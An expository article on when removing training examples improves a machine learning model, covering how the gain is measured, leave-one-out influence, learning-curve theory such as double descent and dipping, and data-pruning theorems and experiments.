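# When Removing Training Data Improves a Machine Learning Model

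## What it means to remove training data, and how the effect is measured

A machine learning model is a program whose behavior comes from examples rather than hand-written rules. Engineers collect the examples, such as photographs labeled with the object they show, and run a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels. More examples usually make a better model, but sometimes a model trained on part of a collection does better on new cases than the same model trained on all of it. The removed part may have contained wrong labels, near-copies or low-quality text, though occasionally it had no obvious flaws. Several fields study this effect, including data pruning, data valuation and machine unlearning, and they do not all measure the same thing.

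### Training, testing and the comparison

The training set is the collection of examples used to train the model. Each training step takes a batch of examples, computes the loss (a measure of how far the model's outputs are from the right answers) and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, and a run may last one epoch or several hundred. Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is a coarser measure than loss. If one classifier gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.9, they are equally accurate on that example, but the usual loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability, is 0.51 for the first and 0.11 for the second. Removing data can therefore lower the loss without changing the accuracy.

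Two training runs on the same data rarely produce the same model, because the starting weights and the order of the batches are random. The seed is the number that fixes these choices. In some experiments the seed also decides which examples are used for training and which for testing, so changing the seed also changes the training data. Daga and Ramu (2026) avoid this in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, a study of image classifiers, by keeping the split fixed, so that a new seed changes only the randomness of training.

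A model's error on its own training examples is too flattering, since the same data went into building it. The standard remedy, which *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) sets out, is to put some examples aside as a test set, build the model from the rest and count errors on the part set aside. An experiment on removal therefore involves three groups of examples: the removed data, the retained data and the test data, which belong to neither. Write D for the full training set, S for the removed part, and A(D) for the model that training procedure A produces from D. Then

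gain = accuracy of A(D without S) on the test set − accuracy of A(D) on the test set,

averaged over seeds. A positive gain means that the model did better for having less data.

Both models must be tested on the same unpruned test set. In *Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML*, a thesis on recommender systems, Winter (2025) removed users with few recorded interactions from five data sets, in some cases leaving as little as 2% of the users, and trained eleven recommendation algorithms on the rest. Traditional algorithms scored higher when the same users were also removed from the test data, but much of this apparent gain came from the test data being easier. The gain largely disappeared on unpruned test data, and performance fell as more users were removed from the training data.

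Test examples can also be too similar to the training data. If Daga and Ramu had split a set of retinal scans by image, about 77% of the test images would have come from patients who also had images in the training set. They split by patient instead, although this changed the main results by less than the spread between runs.

### A model with one weight

Fitting the line y = wx through the origin by least squares means choosing the slope w that minimizes the sum of the squared errors. This slope is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x². For the three points (1,1), (2,2) and (3,0), it is (1 + 4 + 0) / (1 + 4 + 9) = 5/14, or about 0.357.

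Suppose the true relation is y = x, so that (3,0) is a recording error. Removing it gives a slope of 5/5 = 1, the correct value. Removing (1,1) instead, an accurate point, lowers the slope to 4/13, or 0.308, and makes the model worse. If the training set had held only (1,1) and (2,2), removing (1,1) would have left the slope unchanged at 4/4 = 1. The point (1,1) mattered only because it partly offset the error, so an example's value depends on what else is in the training set.

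### The leave-one-out effect

The leave-one-out effect puts a number on this. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, give the usual definition. For a training example j and a test example z,

τ(j, z) = L(z; θ without j) − L(z; θ),

where L is the loss, θ is the model trained on everything and "θ without j" is the model retrained after dropping j. A negative value means that removal helped. The sign is a trap for readers, because some work on data valuation subtracts the other way round, as *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026) does, and there a positive number means that removal helped.

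With (4,4) as the test point and squared error as the loss, the effects in the example come out as follows.

| Point removed | Slope | Loss at (4,4) | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.357 | 6.61 | – |
| (3,0) | 1 | 0 | −6.61 |
| (1,1) | 0.308 | 7.67 | +1.06 |
| (2,2) | 0.1 | 12.96 | +6.35 |

Subtracting each point's terms from the two sums is enough to fill in this table without refitting the line. For logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) describes a formula that approximates the effect without retraining. The effect is harder to measure for deep networks. Approximations exist, but measuring it directly requires training the network again for every example dropped.

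Randomness in training increases the number of runs needed. One pair of runs gives the effect for one seed, but the quantity of interest is the average over seeds, which *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) treats like the average effect of a treatment in a medical trial. The same paper warns that the effect of removing a single example is so noisy that a stable average may take an extremely large number of runs, and that the effects of removing whole groups are steadier. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on tracing a model's outputs to its training data, used 2,550 runs to measure the effects of removing 50 examples, one at a time, from a small language model's training data. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one model on all the data and 50 models with one example missing. Within a seed, every run had the same starting weights and the same batches, except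 that the removed example's batch had seven examples instead of eight so that later batches did not shift.

Statisticians have used "leave-one-out" for a different purpose, estimating a classifier's error rate, since Lachenbruch and Mickey introduced the method in 1968. They drop an example, rebuild the classifier and test it on the dropped example. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) uses "self-influence" for an example's effect on the model's prediction for that same example, and "cross-influence" for its effect on predictions for other examples. A gain on test data is therefore a matter of cross-influence. A photograph of a cat with the label "chair" has high self-influence, since no model would output "chair" for it without having trained on it, but it may have almost no influence on predictions for other photographs.

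The effects of removing training points one at a time do not add up to the effect of removing them together, so a group can matter even when each point in it has an effect of zero. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) gives a toy example in which the points lie in clusters. Removing any one point from a cluster of several leaves the classifier's decision boundary unchanged, so only isolated points have a nonzero effect. If the whole training set is (1,1) and (2,2), removing either point does no harm, but removing both leaves no line to fit.

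### Three meanings of "performance on retained data"

The phrase can refer to the fit to the retained training examples, meaning how well the new model reproduces their answers. This fit can improve for trivial reasons. In the three-point example, removing (3,0) reduces the squared error over (1,1) and (2,2) from 2.07 to 0, because the line is now fitted to those two points alone. A large network that memorizes its training set can fit it perfectly and still do badly on new examples.

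The definition of gain above uses accuracy on held-out data of the same kind, which is the relevant measure of whether a model has improved. Studies of unlearning tend to report it separately from the model's fit to its training data. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) and *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) both report separate accuracies for the removed examples, the retained examples and the test set.

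Performance on another task or on one subgroup can fall even when the average rises. In *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, an early and influential study of pruning, Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021) caution that accuracy tends to hide unequal effects on marginalized groups. In the retinal scans, the largest diagnosis has about 56 times as many images as the smallest, so a model could stop recognizing a rare disease with little change in its overall accuracy. Daga and Ramu therefore also report averages that give each class equal weight. The problem was worse in Winter's pruned test sets, because pruning had removed the users with little history, who are the hardest to serve.

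### Retraining and unlearning

Retraining means training a new model from fresh weights on the retained data only. Unlearning alters the finished model A(D) so that it behaves as if S had never been in the training set, and it takes much less computation. The goal is to match the result of retraining. Triantafillou and colleagues prefer to call this kind of unlearning "untraining", and keep "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behavior of which S is only a sample.

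Neither procedure has to make the model fail on the removed examples. A model retrained without one picture of a cat will usually still recognize the cat, because it learns from many other pictures. It loses only the additional knowledge that came from training on that picture. A drop in accuracy on the removed data is therefore poor evidence that the data are gone, and it has no bearing on gain.

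### Easy examples, hard examples and the margin

Roughly, an easy example is one that the model gets right early in training and with confidence from then on, and a hard example is one that it learns late, never learns, or learns and then forgets. Researchers count a "forgetting event" each time the model gets an example right in one epoch and wrong in the next. Paul and colleagues showed the easiest and hardest examples from a standard set of small photographs. The easiest were plain, typical views of an airplane or a horse, while the hardest were blurry, taken from odd angles, or set against unexpected backgrounds.

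Hard examples include mislabeled ones as well as rare but correct ones. A score that measures only difficulty can rate the two alike, even though removing a rare example may lower accuracy and removing a mislabeled one may raise it. Difficulty also depends partly on the model. Daga and Ramu found that two runs of the same architecture agreed better on which retinal scans were hard to retain than two different architectures did.

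For classifiers, there is also a geometric version based on the margin, which is an example's distance from the decision boundary, the surface where the model scores two classes equally. The margin is positive if the model's prediction matches the example's label and negative if it doesn't. Easy examples have large positive margins, and doubtful ones have margins near zero. *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning* (2026) describes the simplest way to use margins with noisy labels, which is to train a classifier on all the data, discard the examples with negative margins, and train again on the rest. In the case shown there, the second classifier is more accurate.

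### Removing as many examples at random

Removing training examples changes both how many remain and which ones. To separate the two effects, an experimenter also removes the same number of examples at random and retrains in the same way. In the three-point example, removing (3,0) lowers the loss at (4,4) by 6.61, whereas removing one point at random raises it by 0.26 on average, so the benefit comes from the choice of point.

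In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) present a method that flags training images whose labels look wrong. Retraining without the flagged images raised test accuracy by an average of 11.5 points across 22 data settings with noisy labels. As a control, they removed the same number of random images and retrained with the same recipe and seed, which changed accuracy by between −1.7 and +1.8 points. On data with clean labels, where there was little to flag, removing the flagged images changed accuracy by at most 0.13 points.

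Many selection methods do worse against a random subset than their papers suggest. *Unifying Dataset Pruning and Distillation for Efficient Large-scale Compression* (2025) compared a range of methods in a shared evaluation. Many of the most recent methods did not beat a random subset, though pruning methods from several years earlier did. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports a similar result for language models when the pool contains millions of examples.

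Showing that removal improves a model requires comparing it with a model trained on the full dataset. Beating a random subset is not enough, because a well-chosen half of the data may produce a far better model than a random half but a worse one than the full set. The comparison with a random subset is still needed to explain why removal helps. Paul and colleagues plot both baselines.

Training sets with the same number of examples can also contain different amounts of text. In *DeGMatch* (2026), which selects worked solutions for training language models on mathematics, 1,000 random examples contain 6.1 million tokens (words or pieces of words), while the 1,000 longest contain 17.7 million. Training on the longest examples gives a higher score on competition problems, 28.3% against 26.6%. But training on 3,000 random examples, which contain nearly as much text (18.0 million tokens), gives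 30.0%.

### Equal steps or equal epochs

Removing training data also changes the training run, because the number of epochs and the number of steps can't both stay the same. Paul and colleagues trained on the full set of photographs for 200 epochs, which took 78,000 steps. With half the images removed, 200 epochs would take only 39,000 steps, while 78,000 steps would take 400 epochs and use each remaining image twice as often. Researchers therefore have to report which of the two quantities they changed.

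Paul and colleagues keep the number of training steps fixed. *Repeated Random Sampling for Minimizing the Time-to-Accuracy of Learning* (Okanovic, Waleffe and colleagues, 2023) explains that work aimed at saving computing time generally keeps the number of epochs fixed instead, because training on half the data for twice as many epochs saves no time. Either way, a gain may not be due to which examples were removed. It might come from extra passes over the retained examples if the steps are fixed, or from stopping sooner if the epochs are fixed. Stopping sooner can help a model that would otherwise go on to fit its wrong labels. This could affect the results of Li and colleagues, who trained well past the point where test accuracy peaks, but their random control largely rules it out because removing data changes the length of the run equally in both arms.

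The step-size schedule can affect accuracy more than the choice of data. Most recipes shrink the steps gradually over the run, so a run that ends early under the old schedule never reaches the small steps. Okanovic and colleagues cut training on the same kind of photographs to a tenth of the usual number of steps. With the same choice of data, the model reached 83.9% accuracy under the old schedule and 91.7% under one compressed to fit the shorter run.

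Wiegand, Hrycej and colleagues (2026), in *Is More Data Worth the Cost?*, trained a very small language model on nested subsets of news articles under both conventions. With 150 epochs for every subset, accuracy kept rising with size, though about 30% of the data gave 90% of the full-data accuracy. With the same number of steps for every subset, accuracy stopped improving consistently at the largest subsets. A reader who saw only the equal-steps result might conclude that much of the data was useless, when the model had not trained long enough to use it. When every subset gets a single epoch, a reader might instead overestimate the value of extra data, because larger subsets also get more updates. *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay* (2026) points out this problem in its own curves.

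Choosing what to remove also takes computing time. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a hypothetical case in *When Data Selection Pays for Itself*, with a total computing budget of 100 units. If finding the better subset takes 20 units, only 80 remain for training, and a random subset trained with nearly the full 100 may produce a better model. Comparing models trained with equal computing shows whether the smaller set is better data, but judging whether the whole procedure is worth running requires counting the computing used for selection too.

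## Mathematical results on when less data gives lower error

Random removal leaves a smaller sample from the same distribution, so it can improve a model, on average, only if the training procedure does worse with more data. Removing examples by a rule also changes the distribution, which can help even a procedure that always improves with more randomly drawn data. The theorems for the two cases have different conditions, and most have small examples that a reader can check by hand.

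### Random removal and the learning curve

A learning curve plots a training procedure's average error against the size of the training set. The average is over all training sets of that size that the data source could produce, so one unlucky sample cannot make the curve rise. Removing a random example from a random training set of n + 1 examples leaves a random training set of n. On average, this removal lowers the error if the curve rises between n and n + 1 and raises the error if the curve falls.

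Most researchers expect the curve never to rise. Loog, Viering and Mey (2019), in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity*, turned this expectation into a definition. The risk R of a model is its expected loss on a new example. A procedure A is risk monotonic at n if

E[R(A(Sₙ₊₁))] ≤ E[R(A(Sₙ))],

where Sₙ is a random training set of size n. A procedure may satisfy this for one source of data and violate it for another, or satisfy it only above a certain size. It is globally monotonic if the inequality holds for every n and every source on the domain in question.

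When a mean is estimated by averaging n independent points with variance σ², the expected squared error is σ²/n, so dropping points at random always increases this error. Loog and colleagues prove a matching result for fitting a normal distribution with a known spread and an unknown mean. For many other standard procedures, more data can increase the expected error, for several unrelated reasons.

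### Peaking, or double descent

The learning curves of some models have a peak in error where the number of training examples is close to the number of weights. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) dates the first observation of this peak to 1989, in a linear classifier fitted by least squares. This pattern is now better known as double descent, because the error falls, climbs to the peak and then falls again.

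Least squares shows the size of the effect. Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon (2023), in *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision*, restate a known formula for the case where the number of examples n and the number of weights p are both large. Write δ for n/p and suppose that the signal and the noise each have variance 1. The excess error, meaning the error above that of the best linear model, is then

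1/(δ − 1) if δ > 1, and (1 − δ) + δ/(1 − δ) if δ < 1.

With 1,000 weights, this gives an excess of 1.5 for 500 examples, 9.1 for 900, 10 for 1,100 and 1 for 2,000. Deleting 600 of 1,100 examples at random therefore reduces the excess from 10 to 1.5, which is still higher than the excess of 1 for a model that outputs zero for every input.

The model is well specified, because the labels come from a linear rule plus noise, but the fit is unstable when n is close to p. The model then has barely enough weights to pass through every noisy label, and it can do so only by giving some weights extreme values. With far fewer examples, many sets of weights fit the labels and the procedure picks the one with the smallest weights, while with far more examples the noise averages out.

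The usual remedy is regularization, which adds a penalty on large weights to the training loss. A common form, ridge regularization, adds λ times the sum of the squared weights. Loog and Viering cite a proof that the peak disappears if λ is optimal and the inputs vary equally in all directions, although a poorly chosen λ may leave some of it. They also mention that peaking did not seem to occur very often in a collection of learning curves for 20 classifiers on 246 data sets. A gain from randomly deleting data near the peak is therefore mostly a sign that λ needs tuning.

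### Dipping

In peaking, the error rises but falls again with enough further data, whereas in dipping it reaches its lowest point at some finite training set size and never returns to it, even with unlimited data.

A simple example is a classifier with one weight, w, that predicts "plus" when wx is positive and "minus" otherwise. It fits w by least squares, treating the labels as +1 and −1. The label is always plus, but x is 1 in 90% of cases and −20 in the other 10%. Any positive w is therefore wrong in the 10% of cases where x is −20, and any negative w is wrong in the 90% where x is 1.

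After training on a single example, w is positive nine times in ten, so the average error is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18%. A training set of ten examples has a 65% chance of containing at least one −20, and one of those outweighs all the rest, so the average error rises to 62%. With unlimited data, w is always negative and the error is 90%.

The fitting procedure works correctly, because it minimizes squared loss and the negative w gives the lowest squared loss available. The harm comes from training on one measure and testing on another, with a model too simple to do well on both. Loog and Viering identify these two conditions as essential for dipping. The mismatch is common in practice because accuracy is hard to optimize directly, so engineers train on a smoother loss instead. A more flexible model often makes the mismatch harmless.

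### Examples that persist at any sample size

Loog and colleagues ruled out dipping by testing each procedure on the loss it minimizes, and ruled out peaking by allowing far more examples than weights. They proved that linear models without an intercept can still get worse with more data, whether they minimize squared, absolute or hinge loss (a standard loss for classifiers). The usual estimate of a normal distribution's variance when the mean is known can also get worse with more data.

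The construction needs only two points. Fit the line y = wx, as in the previous section, to data in which almost every example is (0.1, 1) and one in 100,000 is (1, 1). The common point alone gives a slope of 10, which fits it perfectly. The rare point calls for a slope of 1 and has a strong pull, because its input is ten times as large. If a training set of n examples contains it once, the squared error on the common point is

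0.81 / (1 + 0.01(n − 1))².

The chance that the rare point turns up is roughly proportional to n. For small n, this chance grows faster than the damage shrinks, so the expected loss rises by about a quarter between n = 1 and n = 99 and then falls. Moving the common point to (0.01, 1) and making the other point even rarer delays the fall until about n = 10,000. The failure persists at any sample size in the sense that, for every n, there is some source of data on which one more example raises the expected loss. With squared loss, though, the expected loss on any one such source eventually falls.

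At n = 99, only about one training set in a thousand contains the rare point, and the rise in average error comes entirely from those few sets. Someone who trains a single model would almost never notice it. The result matters mainly because it shows that error can rise with n even while learning theory's upper bounds on it fall. Many people misread those bounds as a guarantee of steady improvement.

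### What restores monotonicity

Regularization removes the peak but does not always stop error from rising with more data. In one of the two-point examples that Loog and colleagues computed, the plain fit improved steadily with more data, but adding a small penalty made the error rise. Loog and Viering describe a simpler case, estimating the probability of heads for a fair coin. A Bayesian who starts by treating all values of that probability as equally likely predicts heads with a probability of one half, which is exactly right and gives an expected log loss of 0.693. After one flip, the prediction moves away from the true value, to 1/3 or 2/3, and the expected loss rises to 0.752.

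A more general remedy is to train a new model as the data grow, compare it with the current best on validation data (examples set aside for such choices), and switch only if the new one is significantly better. This makes the error rate monotonic with high probability for any classifier, but it may slow down learning. Loog and Viering also report later versions that need no validation data, and a proof by Bousquet and colleagues (2022) that every learnable classification problem, in the standard technical sense, has a monotonic procedure. A rising learning curve is therefore a defect of particular procedures. The remedy avoids using models that the extra data made worse, without removing any data.

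### Dropping the noisiest points from an average

Removing measurements at random never lowers the variance of their average, but removing well-chosen ones can lower it a great deal. Suppose N measurements of one quantity have independent errors, with variance 1 for 90% of the measurements and variance 100 for the other 10%. The variance of the plain average is the sum of the individual variances divided by N², which is (0.9N + 10N)/N² = 10.9/N. The alternatives compare as follows.

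| Estimate | Variance |
|---|---|
| Average of all points | 10.9/N |
| Average after dropping a random tenth | 12.1/N |
| Average after dropping the noisy tenth | 1.111/N |
| All points, with ideal weights | 1.110/N |

The ideal weight for each point is proportional to one over its variance, so a noisy point gets a hundredth of the weight of a clean one. The last two rows are nearly equal, which means the noisy points contain almost no useful information. They do contain some, so a method that used the ideal weights would keep them.

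There is a simple rule for when dropping a single point helps. Let V be the sum of the variances of n points. Their average has variance V/n², and without a point of variance s it has variance (V − s)/(n − 1)². The second quantity is smaller when

V − s < V(1 − 1/n)², or equivalently s > (V/n)(2 − 1/n).

V/n is the mean variance, so dropping a point helps when its variance exceeds about twice the mean. In the example, the mean is 10.9 and the threshold is about 21.8, well below the noisy points' variance of 100. Once the noisy points are gone, the mean is 1 and the threshold is about 2, so removing more points doesn't help.

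The rule can give the wrong answer for groups of points. If half the points have variance 1 and half have 3.5, the mean variance is 2.25 and the threshold is 4.5, so dropping any single point increases the error. But dropping the whole noisy half lowers the estimate's variance from 2.25/N to 2/N. Keeping all the points and weighting them ideally lowers it further, to 1.56/N.

### When selection can beat the full sample

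Kolossov and colleagues extend this reasoning to models fitted by minimizing a loss. They start with N unlabeled examples and a surrogate model, a rough preliminary model that predicts labels better than chance. The surrogate's predictions determine the probability π(x) of keeping an example with input x. They then obtain labels for the kept examples and train the final model on them.

With a fixed number of weights and a growing N, the excess error is approximately ρ/N for some constant ρ, and everything depends on how selection changes ρ. For a model with a single weight,

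ρ = (mean of πg) / (mean of πh)².

The curvature of the loss at x, h(x), measures how firmly an example holds the weight in place. The mean squared slope of the loss at the best weight, g(x), measures how strongly label noise pushes the weight. Keeping more examples increases both means, so adding data can help or hurt. When estimating an average, g is the variance of the point and h is 1, and the formula reproduces the table above.

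Generalized linear models, such as linear and logistic regression, make predictions that depend on a weighted sum of the inputs. Such a model is well specified if, for some value of the weights, the labels arise as it assumes. In that case, g equals h by a standard identity (or is proportional to it, in linear regression), and ρ simplifies to a constant divided by the mean of πh. Removing examples can only shrink that mean. Unweighted selection therefore cannot beat the full sample when the model is well specified and has far more examples than weights.

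A well-chosen subset can still give much lower excess error than a random one of the same size. For example, when a model fits the line y = wx to data with equal noise everywhere and inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the precision of the slope depends on the sum of x². The half of the examples with the largest |x| supplies seven eighths of that sum. Compared with training on all the examples, training on that half raises the excess error by 14%, while training on a random half doubles it.

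Misspecification changes the result. Kolossov and colleagues give each example a score, which for one weight is

Z(x) = 2h(x)G/H³ − g(x)/H²,

where G and H are the means of g and h over all the data. A negative score means that removing a few examples like this one lowers ρ. For an average, Z is twice the mean variance minus the point's own variance, which is the rule derived above. Their Theorem 2 establishes that if a positive share of the data has negative scores, then for every kept fraction close enough to 1 the best unweighted selection beats the full sample. Theorem 3 establishes that this can happen in both linear and logistic regression. Uneven noise is enough. Ordinary least squares treats every label as equally reliable, so a region with very noisy labels has too much influence on it.

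Removing data can lower error even when the labels have no noise. In the least-squares example in their proof, the labels follow a cubic curve exactly, and the large errors that a straight line makes far from the center act as noise. In such cases, removing points can also move the best-fitting line. If the selected examples don't have the same ideal weights as the full population, the error will level off above its minimum however much data there is. Kolossov and colleagues note that a constraint on the selection rule can keep the ideal weights the same, though it makes the formula more complicated.

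The results differ when the kept examples are weighted. A traditional scheme gives each kept example a weight of 1/π(x), so that the subset represents the full sample without bias. Under this scheme, adding data never increases error in the large-sample limit, so the subset never beats the full sample. Adding data also never hurts when the weights are optimal, because any example can be given a weight of zero. The gain from deletion is therefore a gain over training with equal weights. Deletion is a crude form of reweighting that is useful when the best weights are unknown or when nobody wants to change the training procedure.

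### An experiment on street images

Kolossov and colleagues tested data selection on images from a car's camera. The task was to decide whether another car was visible, and always giving the more common answer would be right about 69% of the time. A pretrained network turned each image into 2,048 numbers, which a logistic regression with ridge regularization used to classify it. The training pool held N = 34,345 images, with separate sets of 3,665 for validation and 8,550 for testing. The surrogates were trained on images outside the pool, with 14,720 for the strong one and a tenth as many for the weak one.

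The probability of keeping an image was proportional to (q(1 − q))^α, where q is the surrogate's estimated probability that a car is present. The product q(1 − q) is largest when the surrogate is most uncertain, so a positive α favors hard images and a negative α favors easy ones. With positive α, the final model had a lower test error than one trained on all 34,345 images, as long as at least about 40% of the images were kept. Negative α did worse than random selection.

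The experimenters chose λ on the validation set separately for each amount of data, so a badly set penalty does not explain the full-data model's worse result. The surrogate added outside information, but the weak one used only 1,472 extra images. Together with a 40% subset, that makes about 15,200 images, less than half of the full pool. The strong surrogate gave no better results than the weak one, and it did worse when the pool was cut to 3,434 images.

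When fewer than 30% of the images remained, always taking the hardest, most uncertain ones did much worse than mildly favoring them (α = 0.5). In simulations with 6,870 examples and 3,000 weights, where data are scarce relative to the size of the model, favoring easy examples was generally better. The large-sample theory does not cover this case because it assumes a fixed number of weights.

### Generator and pruner

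*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) covers scarce and plentiful data in one analysis, with the number of weights growing in proportion to the number of examples. Each input x is a vector of random numbers, and three directions define the problem. The true direction determines the correct labels, which are plus on one side of a boundary and minus on the other. The generator, which labeled the training data, has a direction that may differ from the true one. The pruner uses a third direction to decide which examples to keep.

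The generator's quality is ρ, the cosine of the angle between its direction and the true one (unrelated to the error constant ρ above). Its share of wrong labels is arccos(ρ)/π, so a cosine of 0.9 means 14.4% of the labels are wrong. The same formula applies to the pruner. A "keep hard" rule keeps the examples closest to the pruner's boundary, and a "keep easy" rule keeps those farthest from it. The final model is a linear classifier trained on the kept examples with squared loss and a ridge penalty.

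Dohmatob and colleagues derive an exact formula for the test error of this classifier. In 15 simulated settings with 200 weights, the formula differed from the measured error by 1.8% on average. Their theorem on the best pruning rule assumes plentiful data, a vanishing penalty and an excellent pruner. Under these assumptions, the "keep hard" rule gives the lowest error if the generator is also excellent, and the "keep easy" rule does if the generator is poor.

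This theorem identifies which examples to keep when the fraction of data kept is fixed. It compares only subsets of equal size, so it does not by itself show that any subset gives lower error than the full set. A short calculation in the same setting compares the full set with the half chosen by a perfect pruner.

| Training data | Correct labels: error relative to the full set | 14.4% wrong labels, unlimited data: test error |
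|---|---|---|
| Full set | 1.00 | 14.4% |
| Random half | 1.41 | 14.4% |
| Hardest half | 0.42 | 13.2% |
| Easiest half | 0.99 | 4.0% |

The middle column is for a large but finite training set, since every row would have zero error with correct labels and unlimited data. Hard examples have an advantage in this column because of the squared loss. A linear model that fits an average example well gives an output far beyond +1 for an input deep inside the plus region, and the squared loss penalizes this even though the predicted class is correct. Examples close to the boundary don't have this problem, and their labels locate the boundary more precisely. The model is misspecified even though every label is correct, which is consistent with the results of Kolossov and colleagues.

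The explanation is different in the right-hand column. A model trained on unlimited data from the generator reproduces the generator's boundary, including its mistakes. Those mistakes lie mostly near the true boundary, so keeping only easy examples removes most of them. But a perfect pruner has the correct answers, and much of the improvement comes from passing that information to the model.

Dohmatob and colleagues compare less ideal pruners with the full set in four regimes, where the data set is small or large and the generator that labels it is strong or poor. They test keeping hard examples against random removal at every fraction of data kept. In three of the regimes, the error is lowest with all the data. In the fourth, with a large data set and a strong generator, a small set of hard examples gives lower error than the full set.

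However, the paper's stated settings for the strong-generator regimes are inconsistent. A generator and a pruner that both match the truth must match each other, but the paper sets the cosine between them to 0.5. The exact curves are therefore doubtful, though the calculation in the table supports the gain from keeping hard examples when data are plentiful. The figure for the poor generator supports a narrower claim than "more data is better", because it omits the "keep easy" rule, which the theorem favors in that case.

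In a variant of the theory, the pruner can also reject examples whose labels it classifies as wrong. Dohmatob and colleagues use this variant to interpret LIMO and s1, two small collections of worked problems for training language models.

### The test on ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Dohmatob and colleagues used a single network as both generator and pruner. They trained it on some of the real labels, used it to assign new labels (pseudo-labels) to the photographs, and then trained a new model on a selection of the photographs with these pseudo-labels. The more real examples the network was trained on, the stronger it was as a generator.

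Keeping easy examples worked better when the network had trained on 160,000 photographs, but keeping hard examples worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million. In the latter case, the resulting model performed almost as well as one trained on the real labels. The theory predicts this reversal. Every run had the same number of training steps.

The experiment is weaker evidence about removing real data, because it selected from machine-made labels and its best result approached that of the real labels without passing it. It compares selection with using the full set most clearly over repeated rounds, in which each new model learned from the previous model's pseudo-labels. Training on all the pseudo-labels made the models steadily worse, which is called model collapse. Training only on hard examples with valid labels kept performance stable.

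### Pruning the data that trained the pruner

Both theories assume that the pruner is either a perfect guide or trained on separate data. In practice, the same data usually have to train both the pruner and the final model. This complicates the mathematics, because each example has already influenced the pruner that judges it. A mislabeled example pulls the pruner toward its wrong label and so becomes harder to detect.

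*Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning* (the source of the train, discard and retrain procedure in the previous section) solves this problem for linear models on data that form overlapping clusters. The formula for the second model's error corrects for each example's influence on the first model. The paper's example of the discard-and-retrain procedure has two clusters, with 20% of the labels flipped.

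Retraining lowers the error there even though the filter is crude. The clusters overlap so much that even the best possible classifier would misclassify 21% of the points. It would disagree with about a third of the labels, and about half of the examples discarded for that reason would be correctly labeled. Losing so many good examples raises the error, but in this case removing most of the flipped ones lowers it by more. In another application, where all the labels are correct, training only on the examples far from the first classifier's boundary can also give lower error than training on the full set.

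When data is re-used, the best examples to choose can differ from those that are best with a perfect pruner. The same paper considers a learner who can get only a limited number of labels and must use some of them to train the first classifier. With as many unlabeled examples as weights, easy examples work better if the pruner is perfect, as Sorscher and colleagues had found in 2022 for small data sets. But a first classifier trained on the limited labels is too inaccurate for this, and choosing the examples that are easy for it reinforces its mistakes, so hard examples work better. The final error can also have an additional double-descent peak when the first classifier has about as many training examples as weights, because that classifier overfits and selects examples badly.

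All the comparisons in Cui and Lu's paper use a fixed penalty λ. They describe pruning in the flipped-label case as a form of regularization, so a better λ might have achieved the same gain with all the data. In January 2026, they wrote that a precise study of this question was still largely missing. In the experiment on street images, pruning still helped with a tuned λ, which suggests that tuning does not always remove the benefit, but the surrogate in that experiment had trained on separate images.

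## Retraining without single examples, and how much chance explains

The theorems above describe averages over many random training sets. Someone who removes one example from a neural network's training data and retrains gets one score, which mixes the effect of the removal with the effect of a new random seed. The seed nearly always has the larger effect, so a small gain means little until the experimenter knows how much the score varies when only the seed changes.

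*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) calls this spread the "noise floor". The researchers had been treating any difference between two training recipes as a real effect, which assumes that the same recipe always gives the same score. When they changed only the seed, the variance between runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that error bars usually show.

### One example against a new seed

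Nguyen and colleagues measured leave-one-out effects on training sets small enough that they could retrain the model without each example in turn. One set had 150 handwritten digits from three classes of MNIST, and the other had 500 photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small color images in ten classes. They tested on 900 digits and 500 photographs, which gave 135,000 and 250,000 pairs of a training example and a test example. They trained a small image network from ten random sets of starting weights, with and without each training example, and kept the last five saved copies from every run. Each pair therefore had 50 losses with the training example and 50 without it.

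They then computed a p-value for each pair, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the example had no effect. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05. The average was 0.33 for the digits and 0.69 for the photographs.

Most of the noise came from the starting weights. When these were fixed and only the order of batches was random, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.49. Larger models were noisier: on the digits, with only the batch order random, the average rose from 0.025 for a network with two layers to 0.37 for one with three, and to 0.79 for a vision transformer, a much larger kind of image model. Some pairs showed a consistent effect in most of the experiments, but they were rare, and Nguyen and colleagues advise trusting estimates of influence only for such pairs.

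The average p-value of 0.69 shows that the test is not well calibrated, since a well-calibrated test would average 0.5 if no example had any effect. The runs with and without an example share their starting weights in pairs, but the test compares each of the 50 models trained with the example to all 50 trained without it. The spread therefore includes differences between starting weights that a paired comparison would cancel, which raises the p-values. Treating the 2,500 comparisons as independent wrongly lowers them. Removing one example clearly has little effect compared with changing the random seed, but a paired experiment might still detect that effect.

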